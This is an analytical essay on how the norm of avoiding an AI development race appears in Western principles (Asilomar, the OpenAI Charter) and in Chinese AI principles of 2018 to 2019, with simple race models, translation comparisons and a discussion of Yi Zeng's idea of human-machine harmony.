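# Race avoidance and harmony in Chinese AI principles, 2018 to 2019

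## Western race-avoidance norms and the Chinese institutions that met them

In 2018 and 2019, Chinese scientists, technology companies and an expert committee of China's science ministry published several sets of principles for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of their content resembles principles that Western researchers and companies had published shortly before. One set, the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, called for cooperation "to avoid malicious AI race". This phrase reflects race avoidance, the idea that AI developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to neglect safety.

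Race avoidance is a norm, a term Carnegie Endowment (2017) defines as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". On this definition, a sentence on a company's website is not a norm unless people in the same line of work expect each other to act on it. Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm beyond the group that first held it. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* divides a norm's life into emergence, a "norm cascade" in which many actors adopt it, and internalization, when people follow it as a matter of course. In 2017, race avoidance had barely reached the emergence stage anywhere.

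### The Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter

The norm's best-known early wording comes from a conference held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 statements that more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed. Principle 5, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It applies to teams and does not mention states. Two laboratories could compete as hard as they liked and still comply, provided that neither gained ground by skipping safety work.

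Principle 18 is about a different race: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The competitors here are armed forces, and the danger does not depend on carelessness, because weapons that work as designed can still make war more likely or more deadly. Principle 23, "Common Good", concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its developers should follow widely shared ethical ideals and build it "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization", which makes this a cosmopolitan norm.

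Even sympathetic readers doubted that Principle 5 could work. Conn (2017) collected comments on it for the Future of Life Institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* The AI professor Susan Craw thought the principle would be hard to police except through people accepting it. Conn also noted that the Partnership on AI, an industry body that might have organised cooperation on safety, consisted mainly of Western organisations, while companies elsewhere, "especially China", were trying to catch up.

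In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, published a Charter that committed it to the general norm of avoiding a race. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

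The promise is unusually concrete, but OpenAI would itself judge which rivals were value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to race until the promise took effect. OpenAI was explicitly cosmopolitan too, writing that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Eight years later, in *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), did not repeat the promise to stop competing, but wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other AGI developers on safety problems before going further.

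### Why a developer might cut corners

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues on economic grounds that a company with no rivals, and so certain to be first, will spend as much on safety as regulators, liability law and customers make worthwhile. It argues that competition can push spending below that level even when those incentives stay in place.

A small example with invented numbers shows how. Developers A and B are racing to build a system worth 100 to whoever finishes first. Each can be careful and run every safety test, or be hasty and skip some. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins nine times in ten. A careful winner's system always works, but a hasty winner's system fails disastrously one time in five, and then nobody gets the 100. If only one developer is hasty, its expected payoff is therefore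 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The last column also assumes that each developer loses 200 in a disaster.

| Choices | Expected payoffs (A, B), disaster costs only the prize | Expected payoffs (A, B), disaster also costs each 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A hasty, B careful | 72, 10 | 36, −26 |
| A careful, B hasty | 10, 72 | −26, 36 |
| Both hasty | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |

If the only loss from a disaster is the prize, A does better by being hasty whatever B does. A gets 72 rather than 50 if B is careful, and 40 rather than 10 if B is hasty. The same is true for B, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 50, and the rest of the world bears a one-in-five risk of disaster. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't change it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if it trusts the other completely.

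With the extra loss of 200, A does better by being careful if it expects B to be careful (50 against 36), but by rushing if it expects B to rush (0 against −26). Two developers who would both prefer to be careful can therefore end up cutting corners because each suspects the other will. A shared norm could do real good here, since it only has to change what each side expects of the other. The loss would have to exceed 1,500, fifteen times the prize, before care became the better choice even against a hasty rival. So whether declarations of principle can restrain a race depends a good deal on how much of the damage the racers expect to suffer themselves.

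Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar three-way division in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which uses a much more detailed model and was written after the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slower pace. In the model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. As capabilities get further ahead of safety, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone). At middling risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is.

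Fear of an AI race predated Asilomar. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability varies at random between 0 and µ, so a large µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

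Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), capped at 1. If µ is 1 and enmity is total, two teams settle on s = 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams cause one 80 percent of the time. If two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. Race avoidance is connected with the Common Good principle because a team that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

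The two models give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger is lowest when teams know nothing about each other's abilities, since a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival can respond. The results seem to differ because teams in the older model choose once, while firms in the newer one can respond to each other's moves.

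Experimental evidence for this mechanism is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but it carried a growing risk of a personal setback. The researchers predicted more caution when that risk could reach 90 percent than when it was capped at 60 percent, but they found no difference. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. This fits the mechanism, but players risked only their own winnings, and a laboratory game is very different from an AI company.

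### The State Council's plan of 2017

On July 20, 2017, six months after the Asilomar conference, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the cabinet calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says it intends to build China's "first-mover advantage". The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, have some world-leading AI by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan in 2030, or about $148 billion at the exchange rate in the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017).

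On the same timetable, the State Council wanted the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020, an initial system of laws, norms and safety assessment by 2025, and a more comprehensive one by 2030. It asked for research on the ethics of collaboration between humans and machines, and for a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It also promised to take part in global governance and to deepen cooperation on international rules. It listed "robot alienation", which apparently means machines turning against human purposes, among the shared problems.

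The relevant chapter, however, is about laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI". The State Council listed threats to jobs, privacy, law and international relations in its survey of uncertainties, and it treated competition between countries as a reason to move faster. Anyone in China writing ethical principles in 2018 therefore had a mandate from the top of government, but had to reconcile any warning against racing with a national plan to get ahead.

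The State Council also encouraged Chinese companies to take the lead in writing international standards. Officials call the wider aim "discourse power" (*huayuquan*), the ability to set the words and rules of international debate. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the German China research institute MERICS, links Chinese scholars' exchanges on AI ethics to this aim. MERICS also warns against treating all such work as state-driven, since many scholars sincerely want to make AI beneficial and to cooperate across borders. Both motives can shape the same document, and the same author often has both.

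### Ministries, academies and alliances

The State Council put an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the plan. The ministry later formed a committee on AI governance with members from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and private companies. MERICS considers the committee's 2019 Governance Principles the most official Chinese statement on AI ethics of those years.

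The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with companies and products. Its action plan, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), gave industry more immediate guidance and some measurable targets through 2020. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry, leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which was responsible for the industry's 2019 joint pledge.

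*China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) examines the AIIA's membership. A group under four central agencies, including the science and industry ministries, set up the alliance in October 2017 to help carry out the State Council's plan. Companies make up 511 of its 567 listed members, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies hold nearly half the seats in the top tier. The alliance also runs competitions that steer public money to promising firms. The winner of its 2018 medical AI contest received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund. A company that signs an AIIA pledge therefore makes a promise to an organisation that also rewards it for advancing quickly.

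The two main research institutions are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national body under the State Council with many institutes, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a newer institute backed by the science ministry and the city of Beijing. BAAI's founding members included technology companies. BAAI led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and universities and companies also took part.

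Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, links several of these bodies. According to MERICS, Zeng led the drafting of the Harmonious AI Principles, runs BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and governance, and sits on the science ministry's committee. So if the same idea appears in texts from three Chinese institutions, three groups may have come to accept it, or one well-placed person may have introduced it at each.

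### "Community of common destiny"

Chinese drafters already had an official phrase about humanity as a whole and did not need to take such language from Asilomar. "Community of common destiny for mankind" (*renlei mingyun gongtongti*) is the Chinese government's foreign-policy phrase for a shared human future. Xi Jinping, China's president, had used it in speeches abroad since 2013, and in March 2018 the legislature wrote it into the preamble of the constitution. Official translators now prefer "community with a shared future" for the same Chinese words.

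By January 2019 the phrase had entered the Western debate about AGI. Tse (2019) argued for cooperation with China in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, a talk at a later Asilomar conference. The talk's title used the phrase in both English and Chinese, and Tse also showed a Chinese translation of the Charter's sentence about a competitive race.

The Chinese phrase "a shared future for mankind" partly overlaps with Asilomar's Common Good principle. That principle, number 23, contrasts the good of humanity with the advantage of "one state or organization". The Chinese phrase implies no such contrast, and China's government promoted it while planning to lead the world in AI. A Chinese drafter who wrote in 2019 that AI should benefit all humankind could have taken the idea from Asilomar, from Chinese diplomacy or from both, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the wording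 alone.

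## How Western texts reached Chinese drafters, 2018 to early 2019

Translations, attendance lists and citations can at least show what a drafter had the chance to read, and this record is fairly good for the Beijing AI Principles. The OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar principles both had Chinese translations. Several Chinese researchers attended a conference on AGI in January 2019. By then, the future lead drafter had co-written a paper that discusses Asilomar's race language.

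### The Charter and the Asilomar principles in Chinese

OpenAI published its Charter in English and Chinese on April 9, 2018, according to a timeline by TechNode, a news site about Chinese technology. Brian Tse, who later gave the talk on a "shared future in AGI", wrote the Chinese version. A biography in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) describes Tse as a policy affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI who had worked at a Chinese AI hardware start-up. He also led the Chinese-speaking part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited resources and have long worried about AI.

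Tse translated "a competitive race" as 激烈的竞赛 (*jilie de jingsai*), "a fierce contest". *Jingsai* is used for mathematics competitions as well as arms races, so the phrase is perhaps less ominous than the English. But the rest of Tse's sentence states the causal claim behind race avoidance more explicitly. In English, OpenAI feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", which leaves the link between the race and the lack of time a little unclear. In Tse's Chinese, the contest leads to (导致) the lack of time. Tse also used *jingsai* in OpenAI's promise to "stop competing", so a Chinese reader sees the same word for the danger and for what OpenAI promises to give up.

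Other changes in the translation are smaller. OpenAI's "fiduciary duty" to humanity, a legal term for a trustee's duty, became a "primary task" of being responsible to human civilization. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the "safety precautions" in the race sentence could equally be read as precautions against attackers. Tse translated OpenAI's "global community" with an ordinary phrase, 国际化的社区, and didn't connect it to the official language of a shared future until his talk nine months later. A copy of the page from January 2023 still had the Chinese text and credited Tse. By mid-2026 OpenAI had removed the Chinese text but kept the English race sentence.

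The Asilomar principles were translated less well. The Future of Life Institute links to a Chinese version from its own page, and a Shanghai Jiao Tong University course handout prints all 23 principles in English and Chinese. The table compares the handout's wording about racing with Tse's.

| Source | English | Chinese | Literal sense of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | a competitive race | 激烈的竞赛 | a fierce contest |
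| Charter | stop competing | 停止竞赛 | stop the contest |
| Asilomar 5, heading | Race Avoidance | 避免竞争 | avoiding competition |
| Asilomar 5, text | corner-cutting on safety standards | 安全标准上的有机可乘 | openings to exploit in safety standards |
| Asilomar 18 | arms race | 军备竞赛 | arms race |

*Jingzheng* (竞争), in the heading of Principle 5, is the everyday word for competition, including between businesses. Someone who read only the Chinese heading might think the signers wanted to stop competition itself, which the English principle allows. The text below it doesn't help much, because its idiom for "corner-cutting" suggests loopholes that somebody might exploit, rather than a hurried team skipping its own tests. The Chinese version of Principle 19 nearly reverses the English, warning against setting the ceiling on what AI will be able to do too high, instead of against assuming a ceiling. The translation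 of Principle 23, on the common good, keeps the original meaning.

This translation seems to have circulated early. The programmers' site CSDN reposted what appears to be the same text in *人工智能的伦理和价值观* ("The ethics and values of artificial intelligence"), with an introduction that gives the number of expert signers as 844. The institute later gave the number as 1,200.

Other Future of Life Institute documents were also available in Chinese. *AI Open Letter Chinese*, on research to make AI robust and beneficial, appeared in May 2017, two months before the State Council's plan, but doesn't mention a race. The Chinese version of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* is more relevant, because it asks governments to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Its signers include James Chow of the Chinese robot maker UBTECH and Robert Li of Sankobot,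 another Chinese firm. A signature is better evidence than a translation because it shows that somebody read the text and agreed with it. However, these two founders endorsed the idea in Asilomar's Principle 18, which concerns weapons, not the idea in Principle 5, which concerns careless developers.

The Chinese translations probably mattered more for students, lawyers and officials than for researchers. TechNode pointed out that many Chinese researchers read English and knew the English-language statements, while few people outside China knew what Baidu and Tencent had said about AI ethics. A scientist like Yi Zeng, who publishes in English, did not need Tse's translation of the Charter to learn what OpenAI had promised.

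### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute held the January 2019 meeting in Puerto Rico, although it appears in Tse's slides as an Asilomar conference. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund 2019) contains the programme, and the institute's list of participants includes at least eight people from institutions in mainland China. One was Zeng, whose biography already mentions the Linking AI Principles project and the Harmonious AI Principles. Zeng debated possible paths to AGI with three other researchers, including Nick Bostrom, co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*. Tiejun Huang of Peking University sat on a panel about whether to build superintelligence. Tencent's research institute sent three people, and its dean, Jason Si, discussed cooperation between companies and universities on a panel that Tse moderated.

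*AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), a talk on "racing and cooperating", quoted the State Council's line about "first-mover advantage" near the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, distinguished the many AI competitions of the day, which can drive innovation and whose leaders keep changing, from a possible race to AGI that might have only one winner. A race to AGI worried him because of safety, the sharing of benefits and the risk of conflict, and he asked whether people could find a better way to talk about it than as an "arms race".

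An event programme doesn't show who attended which talk, but at least one of these acquaintances became a working relationship. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the Promotion Program's two leads and describes Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director of a China-UK research centre on AI ethics.

Tse spoke on the first morning and began with evidence that Chinese scientists took AGI seriously. He quoted Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher, who thought serious researchers "should not touch strong AI", and Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher who feared that AI could bring human history to an end. He also quoted Zeng's description of a course meant partly to help students prevent "existential and potential risks", so Zeng was already teaching about catastrophic risk before the Puerto Rico meeting.

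Tse then proposed four routes to cooperation:

1. Joint technical research on AI safety. Tse pointed to existing partnerships, such as those between MIT and the Chinese company SenseTime and between Huawei and Berkeley, although these were for AI research in general.
2. Membership of international alliances. Baidu had joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018, which partly answered Conn's complaint that the body was mainly Western.
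3. A transnational "epistemic community" in machine learning, meaning a network of experts who share methods and standards of evidence and whom governments may listen to.
4. Links between Chinese and foreign ethical principles, through the idea of "safe and reliable" AI (安全可靠, *anquan kekao*).

In the first route, cooperation on safety and the pursuit of capability easily went together. Tse supported this route by quoting a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI security and safety, which recommended international research on problems such as systems that fail when someone tampers with their inputs. The same passage also recommended overseas research centres to track the latest progress and a move "from narrow intelligence to general intelligence", so a developer could follow all of this advice and still be racing.

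Tse listed four Chinese statements for the fourth route. Under the Harmonious AI Principles, designers should guard against known and potential safety problems. Tencent wrote in its principles that any future AGI should serve humanity, and Robin Li of Baidu called "safe and controllable" the highest principle for AI. The computer scientist Tan Tieniu, in a speech to the national legislature, asked for AI that was secure, controllable and reliable. None of the four mentions a race. The omission proves little, because Tse was choosing passages about safety. But he plainly wanted Chinese support for cooperation, and he had quoted OpenAI, in his own translation, for the sentence about racing. If he had known of a Chinese equivalent in January 2019, he would probably have quoted it here.

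Near the end, among topics for further research, Tse paired AGI cooperation with three Chinese ideas about world order: the Great Unity (*datong*), *tianxia* and the government's "community of shared future". The Great Unity is an ideal society described in the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, where the world belongs to everyone and people care for the old and young of other families as well as their own. In the early twentieth century the reformer Kang Youwei turned it into a vision of a world without separate states. *Tianxia*, "all under heaven", was an old name for the known world under the Chinese emperor. Zhao Tingyang has revived it as a theory in which the basic unit of politics is the whole world, so that nobody counts as an outsider.

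In all three concepts, the group that matters is humanity, as in Asilomar's Principle 23, but they differ in what they would require of a country that is ahead in AI. In Kang's version of the Great Unity, there would be no rival states left to race. Historical *tianxia* had a centre, and a reader could imagine China leading in AI from that centre for everyone's benefit. A community of shared future leaves sovereign states in place and is compatible with vigorous competition between them. Tse offered the three as subjects to study and did not argue that any of them already implied race avoidance. Still, he had shown an audience that included Zeng how one might present the norm in Chinese terms.

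Zeng would have come across some of these ideas anyway. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Berggruen Institute Announces 2018-2019 Class of Fellows in U.S. and China* lists Zeng and Zhao Tingyang in the same small group of Chinese fellows. The institute is an American foundation with a research centre in Beijing, and the centre's director, Bing Song, was also in Puerto Rico.

### The Linking AI Principles paper

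The best evidence of contact with Western texts dates from December 2018, a month before the conference. Yi Zeng and two colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, released a comparison of 27 sets of AI principles that month, along with a website for searching them. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) covers thirteen sets from academic and non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from companies, including the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter. Only one of the 27 is Chinese, Zeng's own Harmonious AI Principles. Baidu and Tencent may have been left out because, by TechNode's account, they had described their principles mostly in Chinese-language speeches and had not published them as documents.

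The researchers took from each document the text stating its main points, usually the titles of the principles. They then chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, share, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI/superintelligence. They selected keywords for each topic by hand. The keywords for collaboration were "collaboration", "partnership", "cooperation" and "dialogue".

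Since different organisations use different words for the same thing, the team widened these lists with word2vec. This technique turns each word into a long list of numbers, a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it, so that words with similar uses get vectors pointing in similar directions. The team compared the vectors *a* and *b* of two words by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

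The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the made-up two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this score, read down the list until they reached one with an obviously different meaning, and kept everything above it. This added "collaborate" and "collaborative" to "collaboration", and "unfair" to "fairness". They counted a document as covering a topic if any word on the widened list appeared in it even once.

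One document covered all ten topics. The Harmonious AI Principles covered eight, which tied for seventh place, but ranked only sixteenth on keywords because they went into little detail. Companies mentioned collaboration relatively often, and privacy and security relatively rarely. Governments wrote more about security, but they wrote significantly less about accountability than academics did.

These measurements are rough. A passing mention counts as much as a detailed promise, and the government averages are based on four documents. The keyword "partnership" also matches ordinary business deals, so the companies' emphasis on collaboration is poor evidence that any of them would slow down for safety. Zeng and colleagues cautioned that low coverage might only reflect a different emphasis. They still used the results to recommend more attention to safety in universities and companies, long-term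 planning for AGI and superintelligence, and a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles.

In a passage on ambiguous words, the researchers noted that "race" can mean ethnicity, as in a trade union federation's principles on bias, and they classed that use under fairness. In the Asilomar principles, the word refers to "the competition across researchers and nations", and they placed it under collaboration. Zeng had therefore read Asilomar closely enough to notice its use of "race" and decide what it meant.

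That decision changed the norm slightly. Zeng and his co-authors treated the races in Asilomar's separate principles on careless developers and on weapons as one kind of competition, which collaboration would cure. They listed safety as a separate topic, although it was the reason Asilomar's Principle 5 gave for cooperating. On this reading, race avoidance is mainly about getting along and less about the specific worry that developers will skip tests. They did not mention the OpenAI Charter's sentence about races in this passage, perhaps because they worked mostly from titles and OpenAI had put the sentence under the heading "Long-term safety".

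China's Ministry of Science and Technology supported the study through its research centre for new-generation AI, as part of a project on the social ethics of AI. The government was therefore funding research on Western principles in 2018. The study's acknowledgement doesn't show whether anyone at the ministry hoped to adopt those principles, improve on them or compete with them for discourse power.

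The Beijing AI Principles came out five months after the paper. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) names Zeng as lead drafter, so he must have known about Asilomar's clause on AI races when he worked on the Beijing one. That does not show that he took the clause from there. He had worried about existential risk independently, other people drafted the text with him, and anybody in Beijing in 2019 could read about an AI race in the newspapers. Early drafts, or a drafter's account of where the clause came from, would be much stronger evidence of borrowing.

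The paper's conclusion can support either view. Zeng and colleagues advised against "directly adopting any of the AI principles" and wanted to combine many sets into a single framework. An author who followed that advice would not copy Asilomar wholesale but might well restate one of its ideas.

The closest thing to testimony is another talk Tse gave later in 2019. Just after praising the Beijing text's clause on racing, he said he understood that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's warnings and discussions of the Asilomar principles had influenced Chinese thinkers. He did not say which thinkers he meant. Tse was well placed to know, but he was also an advocate, and in the same talk he urged leading laboratories to consider adopting the policies of the Charter he had translated.

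## The Harmonious AI Principles and the meaning of harmony

Yi Zeng wrote the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018, a year before the Beijing AI Principles. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications* names him as the author. Most AI principles of the time were rules for people who build or use AI, and Zeng added rules about how people should treat AI.

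Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, placed attitudes to AI and robots in China, Japan and South Korea on a scale from "tool" to "partner". Zeng's principles are near the partner end. Heath (2020), summarizing the study, writes that Zeng wanted humans and machines to reach harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. Under these principles, for example, AI should have privacy, and humans should not be biased against machines.

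These rules make sense only for machines that Zeng expected later, because a chatbot of 2018 had no privacy to invade. At a workshop in March 2018, described in the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*, he presented his team's attempts to build AI modelled on the brain, including a test of whether a robot could recognise itself in a mirror. He imagined future intelligent creatures with their own interests, values, emotions and dreams, and said people writing AI ethics should think about what mentality humans would need to live alongside such creatures.

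This expectation explains why he thought "human-centered" too narrow. In their comparison of AI principles, Zeng and colleagues complained that existing texts ignored the coming transformation of human society, and they wanted designers to consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Zeng gave another reason six months later, when CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) quoted him contrasting companies' human-centric approaches with a Chinese wish for harmony between people and ecology. A reader can easily accept one reason without the other, since only the first depends on a forecast that machines would have interests of their own.

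Official texts used the phrase despite both complaints. In its 2021 *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which Zeng helped write, the science ministry's committee told developers to "put people first" (以人为本, *yi ren wei ben*), often translated as "people-centred". The clash may be milder than it looks, because Chinese leaders had long used this slogan to mean putting people before economic growth, not before machines.

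### Harmony and sameness

The Chinese word for harmony, *he* (和), has a classical opposite in *tong* (同), sameness. The best-known explanation is in the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle of early China. The Duke of Qi remarks that he and a favourite courtier are in harmony, and his minister Yan Ying replies that they are merely the same. Yan Ying explains that a cook makes a good soup by combining water, vinegar, salt and plums, adding what is lacking and reducing what is too strong. The courtier approves of whatever the duke approves of, which is like seasoning water with water. A minister who brings harmony points out what is wrong in a plan the duke likes.

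In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the same contrast distinguishes the gentleman, who harmonises without being the same as others, from the petty man, who is the same as others without harmonising. Confucian writers also compare harmony to music, in which each instrument plays its own part and fits in with the others without drowning them out. So harmony in this tradition requires difference and allows open disagreement, but rules out domination.

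Zeng translates the saying as "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from late 2020. The slides also present the Japanese ideal of *wa* and the southern African idea of *ubuntu*, that a person is a person through others. Zeng describes *wa* as including "conformity within a social group", which is uncomfortably close to the sameness that Yan Ying warned the duke about.

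"Optimizing symbiosis" is Zeng's modern version of harmony. Gal, writing for the British innovation foundation Nesta, reports that Zeng explained the phrase as referring to a principle in Chinese philosophy by which all forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition. Global Policy's *Contextualizing China's AI Governance* also traces the phrase to Confucian harmony, and extends the bond between people and their environment to machines. In biology, symbiosis means different species living closely together, even when one is a parasite, so "optimizing" presumably means steering the relationship towards mutual benefit.

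It is less clear what anyone should optimise when the benefits conflict. Suppose a data centre runs a medical AI that saves lives but takes water from a river in a dry region. The phrase gives no way to weigh the benefit to patients against the harm to the river, whereas Yan Ying's cook could judge the soup's balance by tasting it.

### Harmony with machines, among nations and in society

Chinese writers on AI use "harmony" for three relationships.

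- Harmony between humans and machines is the subject of Zeng's 2018 principles. It concerns how AI treats people and how people treat AI.
- Harmony among nations is a diplomatic ideal. Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, provides a recent example. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, praised the old Silk Road city of Xi'an for its history of exchange between civilisations and "harmonious coexistence of all".
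- Social harmony is a goal of domestic government. China's leaders made a "harmonious society" an official aim in the mid-2000s, meaning less inequality and also less unrest. Internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" their posts.

Zeng's slides trace harmony within the self, the family and government, among races and countries, and between humans and AI to one Confucian root. This resembles the *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic in which people who cultivate themselves can order their families, then govern their states well and finally bring peace to the world. On that view, success in one relationship prepares the way for the next, but harmony among people need not lead to harmony with AI.

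Suppose two rival states each build an AI to care for old people at home. The assistants are patient and discreet, and their owners grow fond of them and treat them decently. Each government is also rushing to finish the more general system behind its assistant, because it expects whichever state finishes first to dominate the other. Both governments hide what they learn about failures and skip tests of how their systems would behave in a crisis between the two countries. In this case, humans and machines live in harmony in every household without any harmony between the nations.

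Zeng's principles tell designers to guard against potential safety problems, so the two states violate them by skipping the tests. But if the states ran every test and still raced to dominate each other, they would satisfy the safety clause as well and be no closer to harmony with each other.

One of these relationships can also be harmonious while another is not in other cases. Two states could agree to slow AI development and admit each other's inspectors while regarding AI as a mere appliance. A government could also use AI to find and delete complaints about a system it had released too early. Society would look harmonious by official standards, though people would have good reason to distrust both the machines and the government.

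### What interpreters have made of the word

Gal's Nesta essay describes the application of harmony to AI ethics as a contribution unique to China, and most other AI principles as shared around the world, at least in theory. The case for uniqueness is strongest for the idea that people and AI have duties to each other. Western texts in Zeng's comparison mostly put AI below people. The engineering association IEEE wanted AI "always" subordinate to human judgment and control, and IBM thought AI would not realistically become conscious.

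Two other documents in the same comparison weaken the claim of uniqueness. Zeng and colleagues noted that the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian text, promotes the well-being of all sentient beings. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had allowed for an AI to become a "quasi-member of society" if it followed the same ethical guidelines as the Society's human members. Zeng's combination of ideas was unusual in 2018, but others were asking similar questions about machines.

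Gal is also cautious about the idea's influence. In the East Asian study, Gal finds that Chinese policy treats AI mainly as a tool, while partnership appears more in local practice and popular culture, where the robot monk Xian'er has more than a million followers. In the Nesta essay, Gal writes that harmony had not moved from discussion into practice and concludes that Chinese and foreign AI ethics have more similarities than differences.

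*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the ministry committee's principles of June 2019 with the requirements of a European Union expert group, and is less concerned with machines as partners. Fung and Etienne describe harmony as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict. They argue that this idea leads Chinese drafters to encourage good conduct, whereas European drafters prohibit harm. The European drafters require AI to be fair and transparent, while the Chinese drafters want developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" and to keep improving transparency. Fung and Etienne trace the European approach to the Enlightenment and to Europe's experience of totalitarian rule.

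Fung and Etienne describe the difference in wording well, but their Confucian explanation for it is less well supported. The committee's article on harmony also prohibits abuse and malicious use of AI. Soft verbs are common in documents from bodies that have no power to punish anyone, and the Asilomar principles use "should" throughout despite having little Confucian influence. Yan Ying thought a good minister should contradict the duke, so avoiding conflict is only one version of the ideal of harmony. Fung and Etienne also write that the Chinese approach deals with what AI is doing and not with what it might become. This may be true of the committee, but Zeng had started from what AI might become.

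MERICS gives the most suspicious interpretation. Its analysts read the committee's phrase "human-machine harmony" alongside the State Council's 2017 call for stronger "public opinion guidance", and suggest that the phrase may signal an intention to prepare society for more monitoring and governance through AI. They note that the State Council also wanted to use AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes". The committee's principles put harmony in the same article as "societal security", which the analysts take to mean stability on the Communist Party's terms.

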